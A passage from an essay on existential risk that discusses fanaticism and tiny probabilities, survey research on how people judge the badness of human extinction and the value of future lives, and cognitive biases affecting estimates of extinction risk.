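A credence of 1 in 5 million is a very weak basis for deciding what a government should do. Expected value can also let a tiny probability determine a decision when the probability is about facts instead of ethics. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks excellent. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰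 years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory says that for any certain benefit, however good, an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently large is better.
- A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse any increase in a benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
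- A non-transitive theory denies that "better than" is transitive, so a series of improvements can end in a gamble that is no better than the first.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses the term "fanaticism" for a position nearly the same as recklessness. Maximizing expected value leads to it whenever there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The total view sets no such limit, because another good life adds the same value however many lives there already are.

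A person can avoid recklessness by putting a limit on value, being extremely averse to risk, or ignoring very small probabilities. But if total value has a limit, the best choice may depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, because those lives determine how much more value anyone can add. Ignoring small probabilities can prevent people from acting together. Suppose a billion people could each pay for an equal share of the one-point cut, each lowering the risk by 10⁻¹¹. If they all treated any chance below one in a billion as zero, nobody would pay.

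Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles uncertainty about theories of value by expected value, and who gives any credence to a reckless theory, must be reckless herself. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) covers fanaticism and the comparison of theories in separate chapters, and solving one problem would not automatically solve the other. Even if everyone agreed on a common scale for comparing theories, a theory with vast stakes could still dominate.

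Recklessness makes uncertain probability estimates decisive. If a project might secure 10⁵² lives, it beats saving a million people for certain as long as its chance of success is above 10⁻⁴⁶. No evidence would let a researcher distinguish a chance of 10⁻⁴⁶ from one of 10⁻⁵⁶. These chances differ by a factor of ten billion, while asking people for odds instead of percentages changed their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The chance that the researcher's argument is flawed is also usually much greater than 10⁻⁴⁶.

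Researchers often cannot be sure that a project helps. A system for deflecting asteroids could save humanity, but Ord and others worry that somebody would be more likely to use it to send one towards Earth. If a project is almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected value depends on the small difference between two uncertain probabilities. When 10⁵² lives are at stake, a slight change in either estimate can reverse the decision.

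This objection is much weaker against the one-point cut, because one percent is not a tiny probability and societies routinely spend money to avoid less likely dangers. It applies more strongly to a donor whose gift has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making a difference, or to a speculative project that looks worthwhile only because the future might be vast.

### What present lives alone can justify

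People can support a good deal of risk reduction without settling any of these disagreements. Thorstad allows that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, about 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. At the $14.2 million the US Department of Transportation uses for a statistical life, that is worth about $480 billion. The US government could therefore justify a large budget for reducing the risk even if it ignored foreigners and everyone not yet born.

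However, the cost per life saved depends heavily on the probability of extinction. The $250 billion biosecurity programme lowers biological extinction risk by 1 percent of its existing level. If that risk is 2 percent this century, the programme saves 1.6 million of today's eight billion people, at about $156,000 each. That is well below the American standard, although Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria can save a life for $5,000. If the risk is 1 in 20,000, the programme saves only 4,000 people, at more than $60 million each, which exceeds both figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models include both of these risk levels. The programme might also prevent smaller epidemics, which the calculation leaves out. That benefit could make it worthwhile even if extinction is very unlikely.

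The case for reducing risk to protect people alive today also depends on when a disaster would happen. Extinction in 2095 would kill few of them, mostly those who are now children, so this argument favours protection against dangers in the next few decades.

It also gives almost equal weight to Parfit's two wars, since one kills 7.92 billion people and the other eight billion. A government that counted only present lives would have little reason to build the kind of refuge the Future of Humanity Institute page describes, with a small quarantined population and supplies for a decade or more. A refuge for 1,000 people would save at most 1,000 of those now alive, and bed nets could save as many for about $5 million. On the total view, the same refuge could be worth more than almost anything else the government buys, because those 1,000 people might be the ancestors of everyone who comes later.

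## How people judge how bad extinction would be

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him and see a larger difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber first tested this 35 years later in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), surveying about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Parfit's prediction was right, but small changes to the question changed many people's answers.

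In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent said human extinction would be bad. Respondents felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), and the better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

### Testing Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's thought experiment, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and his "nuclear war" with "catastrophe" because the cause didn't matter to the question. They lowered his 99 percent to 80 so that participants would find it easier to believe that humanity could recover.

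Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or between 80 percent and everyone dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In a world of eight billion, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first.

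Some participants saw only this basic version. The researchers randomly gave the others one of four altered versions:

- The catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- It leaves 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- It kills people as in the basic version, but a reminder asks participants to consider the long-term consequences. It says that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survive, and will have no future if everyone dies.
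- Humanity has a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it goes extinct. If 80 percent of people die, it recovers first and then enjoys the same future.

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
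| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra version tests whether sympathy for individual victims explains the usual answer. People presumably feel less for each dead zebra than for each dead human, so the number of deaths should matter less to them, and more of them found extinction uniquely bad. But people are also used to thinking of wild animals as species that need conserving, and someone who cares little about any particular zebra may still want the species to survive. This version may therefore have added a reason to fear extinction as well as weakening concern for victims.

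In the sterility version, humanity can end without anyone being killed. Answers clearly differed from those to the basic version in Britain, but in the United States the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. If everyone is sterile, the last generation will grow old with nobody younger to look after it, and Scheffler's story of an infertile world suggests that many of its activities would seem pointless. If only 80 percent are sterile, other people's children prevent both problems. A participant could therefore find universal sterility uniquely bad without caring about future people.

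The reminder gave participants little new information, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues infer that people tend to neglect the long-term consequences unless somebody mentions them. That is plausible, since people who had already weighed those consequences would have little reason to answer differently. However, the reminder covered only one side of the comparison, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. A matching reminder about the victims' pain would have shown whether people follow any prompt they get.

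The version with a very good future changes the facts as well as drawing attention to them. The difference between 50 and 77 percent in Britain shows that many people think the quality of the future matters. It doesn't show that the 77 percent were right and the 23 percent wrong, because participants were answering a different question in each version. This version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of them may have been responding to that loss rather than to the lost happiness of people who would never live.

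### Limits of the design

Participants could say only which difference was greater, not by how much. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be as bad as four billion deaths. For her, the step to extinction, which kills 1.6 billion people, is as bad as 5.6 billion deaths. That is still less than the 6.4 billion deaths in the first step, so she would count among those who do not find extinction uniquely bad, even though most of the badness she sees in the step to extinction comes from losing future generations.

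The basic version also left participants to guess what would happen after 80 percent of people had died. Anyone who expected the survivors to die out, or to live miserably for centuries, could choose the first difference and still agree with Parfit that the loss of the future matters most. The survey did not measure these expectations, and the reminder changed them by stating that recovery was possible.

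The researchers also put the main question only to people who had ranked the outcomes as expected, which left out 17 percent of the British participants who saw the basic version and about a third of the Oxford students. The altered wording could have affected the ranking too, so the remaining groups may not be strictly comparable. But the pattern remains when everyone is counted. The shares in Britain are 19 percent for the basic version, 39 percent with the reminder and 67 percent with a very good future. In the United States they are 16, 33 and 60 percent.

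In a separate study of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent of those who ranked the basic outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. This shows that the question detects a real difference between people, but not whether the judgement led them to the cause or whether they learned it from others who work on the cause, many of whom know Parfit's example.

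The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both support work on existential risk, funded Schubert and colleagues. The team registered its plans for the two largest studies in advance and published its data, which limits how far anyone's hopes could have shaped the results. But the same team ran the repeats in the United States and Oxford, so these test whether the result holds for other groups of people, without testing whether other researchers would find it too.

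In an article also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, written for an Oxford ethics blog, Schubert concluded that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". He suggested that the wording of questions may matter especially on this subject because it is hard and most people have thought little about it.

### Whether people value additional lives

The answers to the basic version would make sense if most people were indifferent to whether more happy people come into existence, as philosophers often suppose. For example, Pettersson (2013) says in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* that many people seem to share some version of this view. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether people hold it as part of nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

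In one experiment, people imagined a world of a million inhabitants whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good", they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.1. They therefore judged that the happy person made the world better by about as much as the unhappy person made it worse. This contradicts both neutrality about happy lives and the Asymmetry, at least for judgements about which world is better.

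People may still think differently about what they ought to do. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, by the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a finding that people wanted about 100 happy inhabitants for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. When Caviola and colleagues asked only whether a world was better than nothing, people accepted about three to one, or about 1.5 to one if happiness and suffering were equally intense. People can therefore call an additional happy life good without feeling a duty to create it.

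The value people placed on additional happy lives also fell as the population grew. Participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. All the inhabitants were happy in one version of the experiment and unhappy in another. Ratings above 4 in this table favour the larger civilisation:

| Number of inhabitants at a time | Everyone is happy | Everyone is unhappy |
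|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred larger happy populations when the numbers were in the thousands, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. This conflicts with the total view, on which a happy civilisation ten times as large is ten times as good. Participants may have worried about overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out and the researchers excluded people who did not accept that. They did not simply lose track of large numbers, because their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger with each increase in population size.

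Other answers are harder to defend. Participants compared two civilisations, one with 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and one with another 1,000 people at −90 in addition to those at −100. They tended to prefer the second, which has a better average but nearly twice as much suffering. But when the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, participants said it is bad.

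Prompting people to reflect instead of following their intuition moved their answers slightly towards the total view. On a scale from 1 (the average view) to 7 (the total view), the mean rose from 3.3 to 3.9 for happy populations and from 2.7 to 3.0 for unhappy ones, though the second rise could be due to chance. Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people may support a broadly total view after careful thought. These figures show a weaker preference for the average view, which is far from accepting that 10¹⁶ future lives should dominate present concerns.

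Two experts evaluated the work for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Summarising their evaluations, Reinstein called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what the general population thinks.

### How much priority people give to prevention

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked what people want society to do about the risk. Their five studies included 2,147 people, all American except for 143 in China. In three surveys, between 66 and 70 percent said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said that it would be good. The rest, roughly a quarter, called it neither, which is a large share given that extinction would mean the death of everyone alive. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly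 for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore do consider long-term losses when a survey offers them as a reason.

How highly people ranked preventing extinction depended on what they compared it with. In one survey that mentioned no other problems, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, Americans ranked it against seven other aims. On average it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

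Coleman and colleagues also asked participants how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, a difference that could be due to chance. The Chinese participants came from an online panel, and 59 of the 202 recruits failed an attention check, so the similarity is only preliminary evidence about cultural differences.

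A moral view that counts only people now alive does not easily explain a threshold of 30 percent. A 1 percent risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths among the 340 million people in the United States, not far below the 3.9 million who would die on its roads in a century at the 2024 rate. A 30 percent risk means about 100 million. People could reasonably set a high threshold if they thought little could be done, since spending on a danger that nobody can reduce is a poor use of money. In one of the surveys, 92 percent said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but some of them may have thought the reduction would be too small to justify the spending.

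One experiment included an exercise meant to make the scale of extinction easier to see. Before giving their threshold for extinction, some participants gave one for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. If someone's threshold for the city is 40 percent and they care about deaths in proportion to their number, their threshold for eight billion deaths should be 8,000 times lower, or 0.005 percent. The exercise lowered the median threshold for extinction, but only from 20 to 9.5 percent, and it had no clear effect on how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems.

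In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most could then solve practice problems, but the training changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have priorities that are fixed for other reasons. The researchers did not closely examine one of the most obvious of these other reasons, a moral preference for helping people who are suffering now.

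Larger and more representative surveys may settle some of this. ORI, an American research institute, started a project in May 2025 that includes nationally representative surveys and experiments. The project description, *The End of the World*, calls the existing literature "scanty".

### Birds, large numbers and single victims

Scope insensitivity is the tendency of people's valuations to rise far less than proportionally with the number affected. The standard example is a 1992 study by the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues. They asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

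Each person in the study saw only one of the three numbers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same however many birds there are. It is also possible that people decide what they can afford to give to a good cause and give that amount.

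Exxon funded the study after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, when the company faced claims for environmental damage that economists could estimate with such surveys. Economists who defended the method objected that the questionnaire had also described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population, so all three losses would have looked small to someone who paid attention to the percentages. In 1997, the economist Richard Carson reviewed several dozen valuation surveys and found that in most of them people would pay more for a larger benefit.

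This shows that complete insensitivity to scope is not the rule, but a survey can pass such a test even if payments rise only modestly. If people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000, they would be sensitive to scope and still value each additional bird at almost nothing. It is also not obvious that payments should rise in proportion to the number of birds. Few households could afford $8,000 for birds, and someone who mainly wants the species to survive has no reason to pay 100 times as much to save 100 times as many. The study is therefore good evidence that stated payments can be a bad measure of how much people think is at stake, and weaker evidence that people are wrong about the value of birds.

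The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied the same problem with human lives. He uses the term "psychic numbing" for the way feeling fails to keep up as the number of victims grows. In a 1997 experiment he worked on, participants rated aid that would save 4,500 refugees as more valuable in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. Caviola and colleagues describe a similar result by the psychologist Daniel Bartels, whose participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. The case for calling this judgement a mistake is much stronger, because few of us would defend letting five more people die for the sake of a better percentage. Bartels also found that the preference weakened when people thought about it.

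In a 2007 article on genocide, Slovic described two reasonable ways to value lives. Harm could rise in proportion to the number of deaths, or it could rise faster once the losses threaten the survival of a whole group. The second view is close to Parfit's judgement about extinction. Numbing conflicts with both views because it makes each additional death matter less to people.

Numbing could explain the answers to Parfit's comparison, but so could accurate counting of deaths. Someone who considers only the number of deaths would judge the step from nobody to 80 percent dying to be four times as bad as the step from 80 percent to everyone. If the felt badness of a disaster grew only with the square root of the number of deaths, the first step would feel about 8.5 times as bad as the second. Both people would choose the first difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking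 people to compare no catastrophe with one that kills 10 percent of people and one that kills 90 percent. Someone who counts deaths would say that the second step is far worse, while a sufficiently numb person would say that the first is. Participants in the original survey also saw all three outcomes side by side, which makes the numbers harder to ignore than they were in the bird study.

A related claim is that people give more to help a particular person than to help people described only by statistics, which is called the identifiable-victim effect. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.83 out of $5 when they read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.17 when they read about millions of hungry Africans. Participants who were told about the effect beforehand gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions. If the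 effect is real, it should put future generations at a great disadvantage, since nobody can name or photograph a person who has not been conceived.

Further studies have given the effect little support. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated this experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. Lee and Feeley had earlier combined many studies and found a very small average effect. Stories about individuals may still raise more money in some circumstances, but the effect is too uncertain to explain much about attitudes to extinction.

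### Are people mistaken?

Some readers took the 2019 study as evidence of a defect in human thinking. Warren (2019), for example, reported it for the British Psychological Society under the title *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*. The study alone doesn't establish a defect, because a psychological explanation for a popular moral view doesn't show that an unpopular alternative is correct.

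A debunking argument tries to supply that step by showing that people would have a certain intuition whether or not it was true, which would make the intuition poor evidence. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether utilitarianism or our intuitions are wrong when the two conflict. Those who blame the intuitions can point out that a short reminder doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, and that how people rank extinction against other problems depends heavily on how they are asked. In both Britain and the United States, people who scored higher on a short test of whether they check a tempting first answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If the usual judgement comes from not thinking about the future, it is poor evidence of how much the future is worth.

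This is a good reason not to treat the answer of the 77 percent of British participants who chose the first difference in the basic version as a guide to what they would believe after more thought. It gives less support to Parfit's view, because the people who changed their answers had heard one consideration in his favour and none against him. The link with the reflection test is only a correlation, and the test uses puzzles with correct answers that anyone can check. People who are good at such puzzles may be more inclined to treat ethics as arithmetic, and critics of the total view dispute that ethics works that way.

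The opposing side says that the majority's view may be defensible and survive reflection. A respondent with a person-affecting view would choose the first difference without neglecting the long-term consequences, because she thinks they do not count in the relevant way.

The data give this defence only limited support. A strict person-affecting view implies the same answer even if the future would be wonderful, but only 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans gave that answer in the version with a wonderful future. The ratings of happy newcomers also weaken the defence. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a paper on how utilitarian ideas relate to everyday moral thought, says that there is "little reason to think that lay people employ explicit ethical theories". Most respondents probably did not have a worked-out person-affecting view in mind. But people can respond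 to the considerations behind a theory without holding the theory, and many of them evidently think that killing someone is much worse than failing to create someone.

Intuitions in favour of vast futures can be debunked too. Natural selection would favour creatures that care about their descendants and the survival of their group, whether or not the group's end would be bad in itself. People who imagine a future without war or sadness may be reacting to an attractive story, just as people who imagine an oily bird react to a picture. Nobody can distinctly imagine 10¹⁶ lives, so someone who feels that such a future is overwhelmingly important has no better emotional grasp of the number than someone who feels nothing. Defenders of the total view can reply that they rely on the argument that each life counts equally, not on a feeling about the total, but they still need an intuition to support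 the premise that a life that never begins is a loss.

The case that people are making a mistake is strongest when their answers conflict with standards they accept. Somebody who agrees that every refugee's life matters equally has made a mistake if she prefers saving 225 refugees to saving 230. Participants who preferred a world with 1,000 more unhappy people, and then said that adding such people is bad, were similarly inconsistent. But experiments on attention or arithmetic cannot settle whether possible future people count at all, which is what the two sides dispute.

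Public intuitions can still have some weight in the philosophical debate. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, a paper on how people judge that problem, appeals to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. When the public's judgements differ sharply from a philosopher's conclusion, that can be a reason to re-examine the argument for it. First reactions to a single survey question are a poor basis for this. Judgements that people kept after hearing the best arguments on both sides, and after learning how their answers to related cases conflict, would be much better. The experiments so far have offered only a reminder, a prompt to reflect or 15 minutes of training.

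## How people judge how likely extinction is

People may misjudge the probability of extinction as well as its badness. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied decades of experiments on errors of judgement to global disasters. The experiments dealt with letters, floods, student theses and forgotten wars, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet run any on existential risk. He said the results were robust, but later work has confirmed some of them better than others.

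### Disasters that nobody remembers

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk. In the standard demonstration, from 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five consonants they tested are all more common in third place, whereas most consonants are more common in first place. People who relied on that general pattern would have given the same wrong answers. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates did not follow ease of recall.

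Research on how people judge causes of death is more relevant. In a 1978 study, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that the errors closely matched how much newspapers reported each cause. But people who are unsure of a number also tend to guess too close to the middle of the range, so they overestimate how common rare things are. That tendency would raise their estimates of how likely extinction is.

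The closest parallel is how people judge floods. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates reported that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Later research suggested that when dams stop the regular small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does more damage. If people judge disasters in general by the worst past one, the worst they can imagine may be something like the Second World War.

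Hindsight bias probably adds to this complacency. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as much more likely than other students did. Another team replicated the result in 2021. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, 24 percent of people who knew only what a city had known beforehand thought it should have taken precautions against a flood. Among people who knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent, and telling others to guard against hindsight made no difference. People who think past disasters were easy to foresee may also expect to see the next one coming, though these experiments did not test that.

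### Detailed stories and long lists

Adding details to a story can make it more believable, even though each detail makes it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Of 88 students, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking is wrong, and the error is called the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters made a similar error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher figure for the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

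The Linda result is easy to reproduce, but it depends on the wording. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

Because of this fallacy, "terrorists steal an altered virus from a laboratory, release it at an airport, and the pandemic kills everyone" may seem more likely than "a pandemic kills everyone this century", since it has a culprit and a plot. Suppose the theft has a probability of 10 percent, the release 30 percent if there is a theft, and the death of everyone 1 percent if there is a release. The story then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000. The shorter statement must be at least as probable, because it includes this story and every other way a pandemic could kill everyone.

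Details can also make people feel too safe. If humanity's survival requires five independent safeguards to work, and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59 percent.

Detailed stories in fiction could make a robot uprising seem more likely and a dull danger seem less likely. Yudkowsky complained that reporters cited the *Terminator* films in articles on AI as if the events had happened before and might happen again. But he also noted that in many films somebody saves the world at the end, which could make people too hopeful.

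People tend to make the opposite error with separate dangers, underestimating the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 52 percent. Extinction could also come about in many ways. Ten independent risks of 0.5 percent each give a combined risk of about 4.9 percent, and somebody who dismisses each one as negligible will also dismiss the total.

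Listing possible causes separately can instead lead people to overestimate the total. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated a 58 percent chance that a random death was due to natural causes. When others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. An author who lists 20 ways for humanity to end, and gives each at least 1 percent because smaller numbers feel meaningless, will get a high total whatever the evidence.

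### Anchors, confidence and feelings

Anchoring means that people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. A 2014 project with 36 samples of participants also found strong anchoring, but its anchors were true hints, such as that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, so it doesn't show that a random number has the same effect. Anchoring can push estimates of extinction risk up or down, depending on the anchor. A reader who has just seen Ord's one in six will probably give a higher estimate than one who has just read about the much smaller risk from asteroids.

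Overconfidence is easiest to see in extreme probabilities. When people said the odds were 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73 percent of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time. In another study, people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the answer to a factual question, but 43 percent of the answers fell outside. Experts did no better in some tests. Seven leading engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

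Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert puts the odds at a million to one without statistics or a well-tested model, the real figure is probably more like twenty to one. This is a useful warning about overconfidence, but it isn't a reliable way to correct such estimates, because the size of the error varies with the questions and the people. The warning also applies to anyone who is almost certain that extinction is coming.

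People who use the affect heuristic judge the risks and benefits of something by their general feeling of liking or disliking it. In an experiment from 2000, people who were told that a technology had greater benefits also thought it less risky, though they were told nothing about its risks. A larger replication two decades later broadly confirmed this. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He once expected the greatest benefits from AI and had no anxiety about it, and he concluded only after years of work that such a powerful technology was also especially dangerous. The heuristic lowers enthusiasts' estimates of risk and raises those of people who dislike a technology for other reasons.

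Availability, hindsight and the neglect of long lists mostly lower estimates of how likely extinction is, while vivid scenarios and unpacked lists mostly raise them. Nobody has measured how large each effect is for extinction, so analysts cannot calculate their net effect and correct for it.

Pointing to the other side's biases does not settle the size of a risk either. An astronomer who is terrified of asteroids may still have calculated an orbit correctly, which others can find out by checking the calculation. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases can reason worse if they look for them only in their opponents. He cites an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students who knew more about politics were more prone to find fault with arguments they disliked. An accusation of bias is useful when it leads to a specific check, such as asking which details of a scenario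 are unnecessary.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and every prediction whose date has passed has failed. Some came from scientists. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a calculation in *Science* that population growth would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna on the future of civilisation. The formula fitted past population figures well, but it gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number, because it could not predict that birth rates would fall.

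Bostrom cites two quite different forecasts as possible examples of overconfidence, neither of which predicted human extinction. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed a few million. The Club of Rome's 1972 report, *The Limits to Growth*, used a computer model to explore several scenarios. It warned that if trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and nearly half of that period remains.

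Suppose 50 people have each announced a catastrophe and all were wrong. If such announcements came true 4.5 percent of the time, there would still be a one in ten chance of 50 failures in a row. The record is therefore strong evidence against believing the next announcement outright, but it cannot show that the chance of its coming true is below 1 percent. This reasoning also assumes that the next warning resembles the earlier ones, and the failure of a prophecy based on the Mayan calendar is not evidence about the reliability of virologists.

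False alarms also make a new warning less informative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in some decade is 1 percent, and scientists would give warning 90 percent of the time if one was coming. If they also raise the alarm in half of all safe decades, the probability of catastrophe after a warning is only 1.8 percent. If they raise it in 90 percent of safe decades, the probability stays at 1 percent. A warning would lower the probability only if alarms were more common in safe decades than in dangerous ones. A long record of false alarms is therefore a good reason to ignore the alarm and look at the evidence.

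Some predicted disasters may also not happen because people act on the warnings. The Vienna conference discussed whether warnings can prevent disasters or make them worse. A warning that worked is usually hard to tell from a mistaken one, since no disaster follows in either case.

Confident reassurances also have a poor record. When Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi called it a remote possibility, and that when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said about 10 percent.

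### Whether people avoid the subject

On the Future of Humanity Institute page, Bostrom doubts that people give low estimates because they cannot bear to think about extinction, since many people work on war, famine and disease, which are just as gloomy. He suggests that existential risk seems silly, because it has never happened and attracts cranks, and impersonal, because it has no identifiable victims and is nobody's particular responsibility. He offers no data, but a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, fits his view. Without prompting, 49 participants commented that they rarely or never thought about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or something similar. Only seven chose "annoying or aggravating" to describe it.

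An even simpler explanation may be that people believed humanity was indestructible. Torres (2026) argues in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that virtually everyone believed this for nearly all of Western history. They would have had no need to avoid the subject.

Optimism bias could lower estimates even among people who feel no fear. In 1980, Neil Weinstein found that students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as a heart attack. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that part of this result may be a statistical artefact. For example, if 5 people in 100 will get a disease and everyone knows who they are, the other 95 are right to call their own risk below average. The finding is also about how people compare themselves with others, and in an extinction everyone has the same fate, so people who expect to be luckier than their neighbours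 may not expect humanity to be lucky.

Terror management theory makes the stronger claim that awareness of death would paralyse people if they did not protect themselves with self-esteem and a culture that will outlive them. Extinction threatens the culture as well as the person, so the theory seems to predict that people will avoid thinking about it. In the theory's best-known experiments, Americans who had just written about their own death became more favourable towards someone who praised the United States and less favourable towards someone who criticised it.

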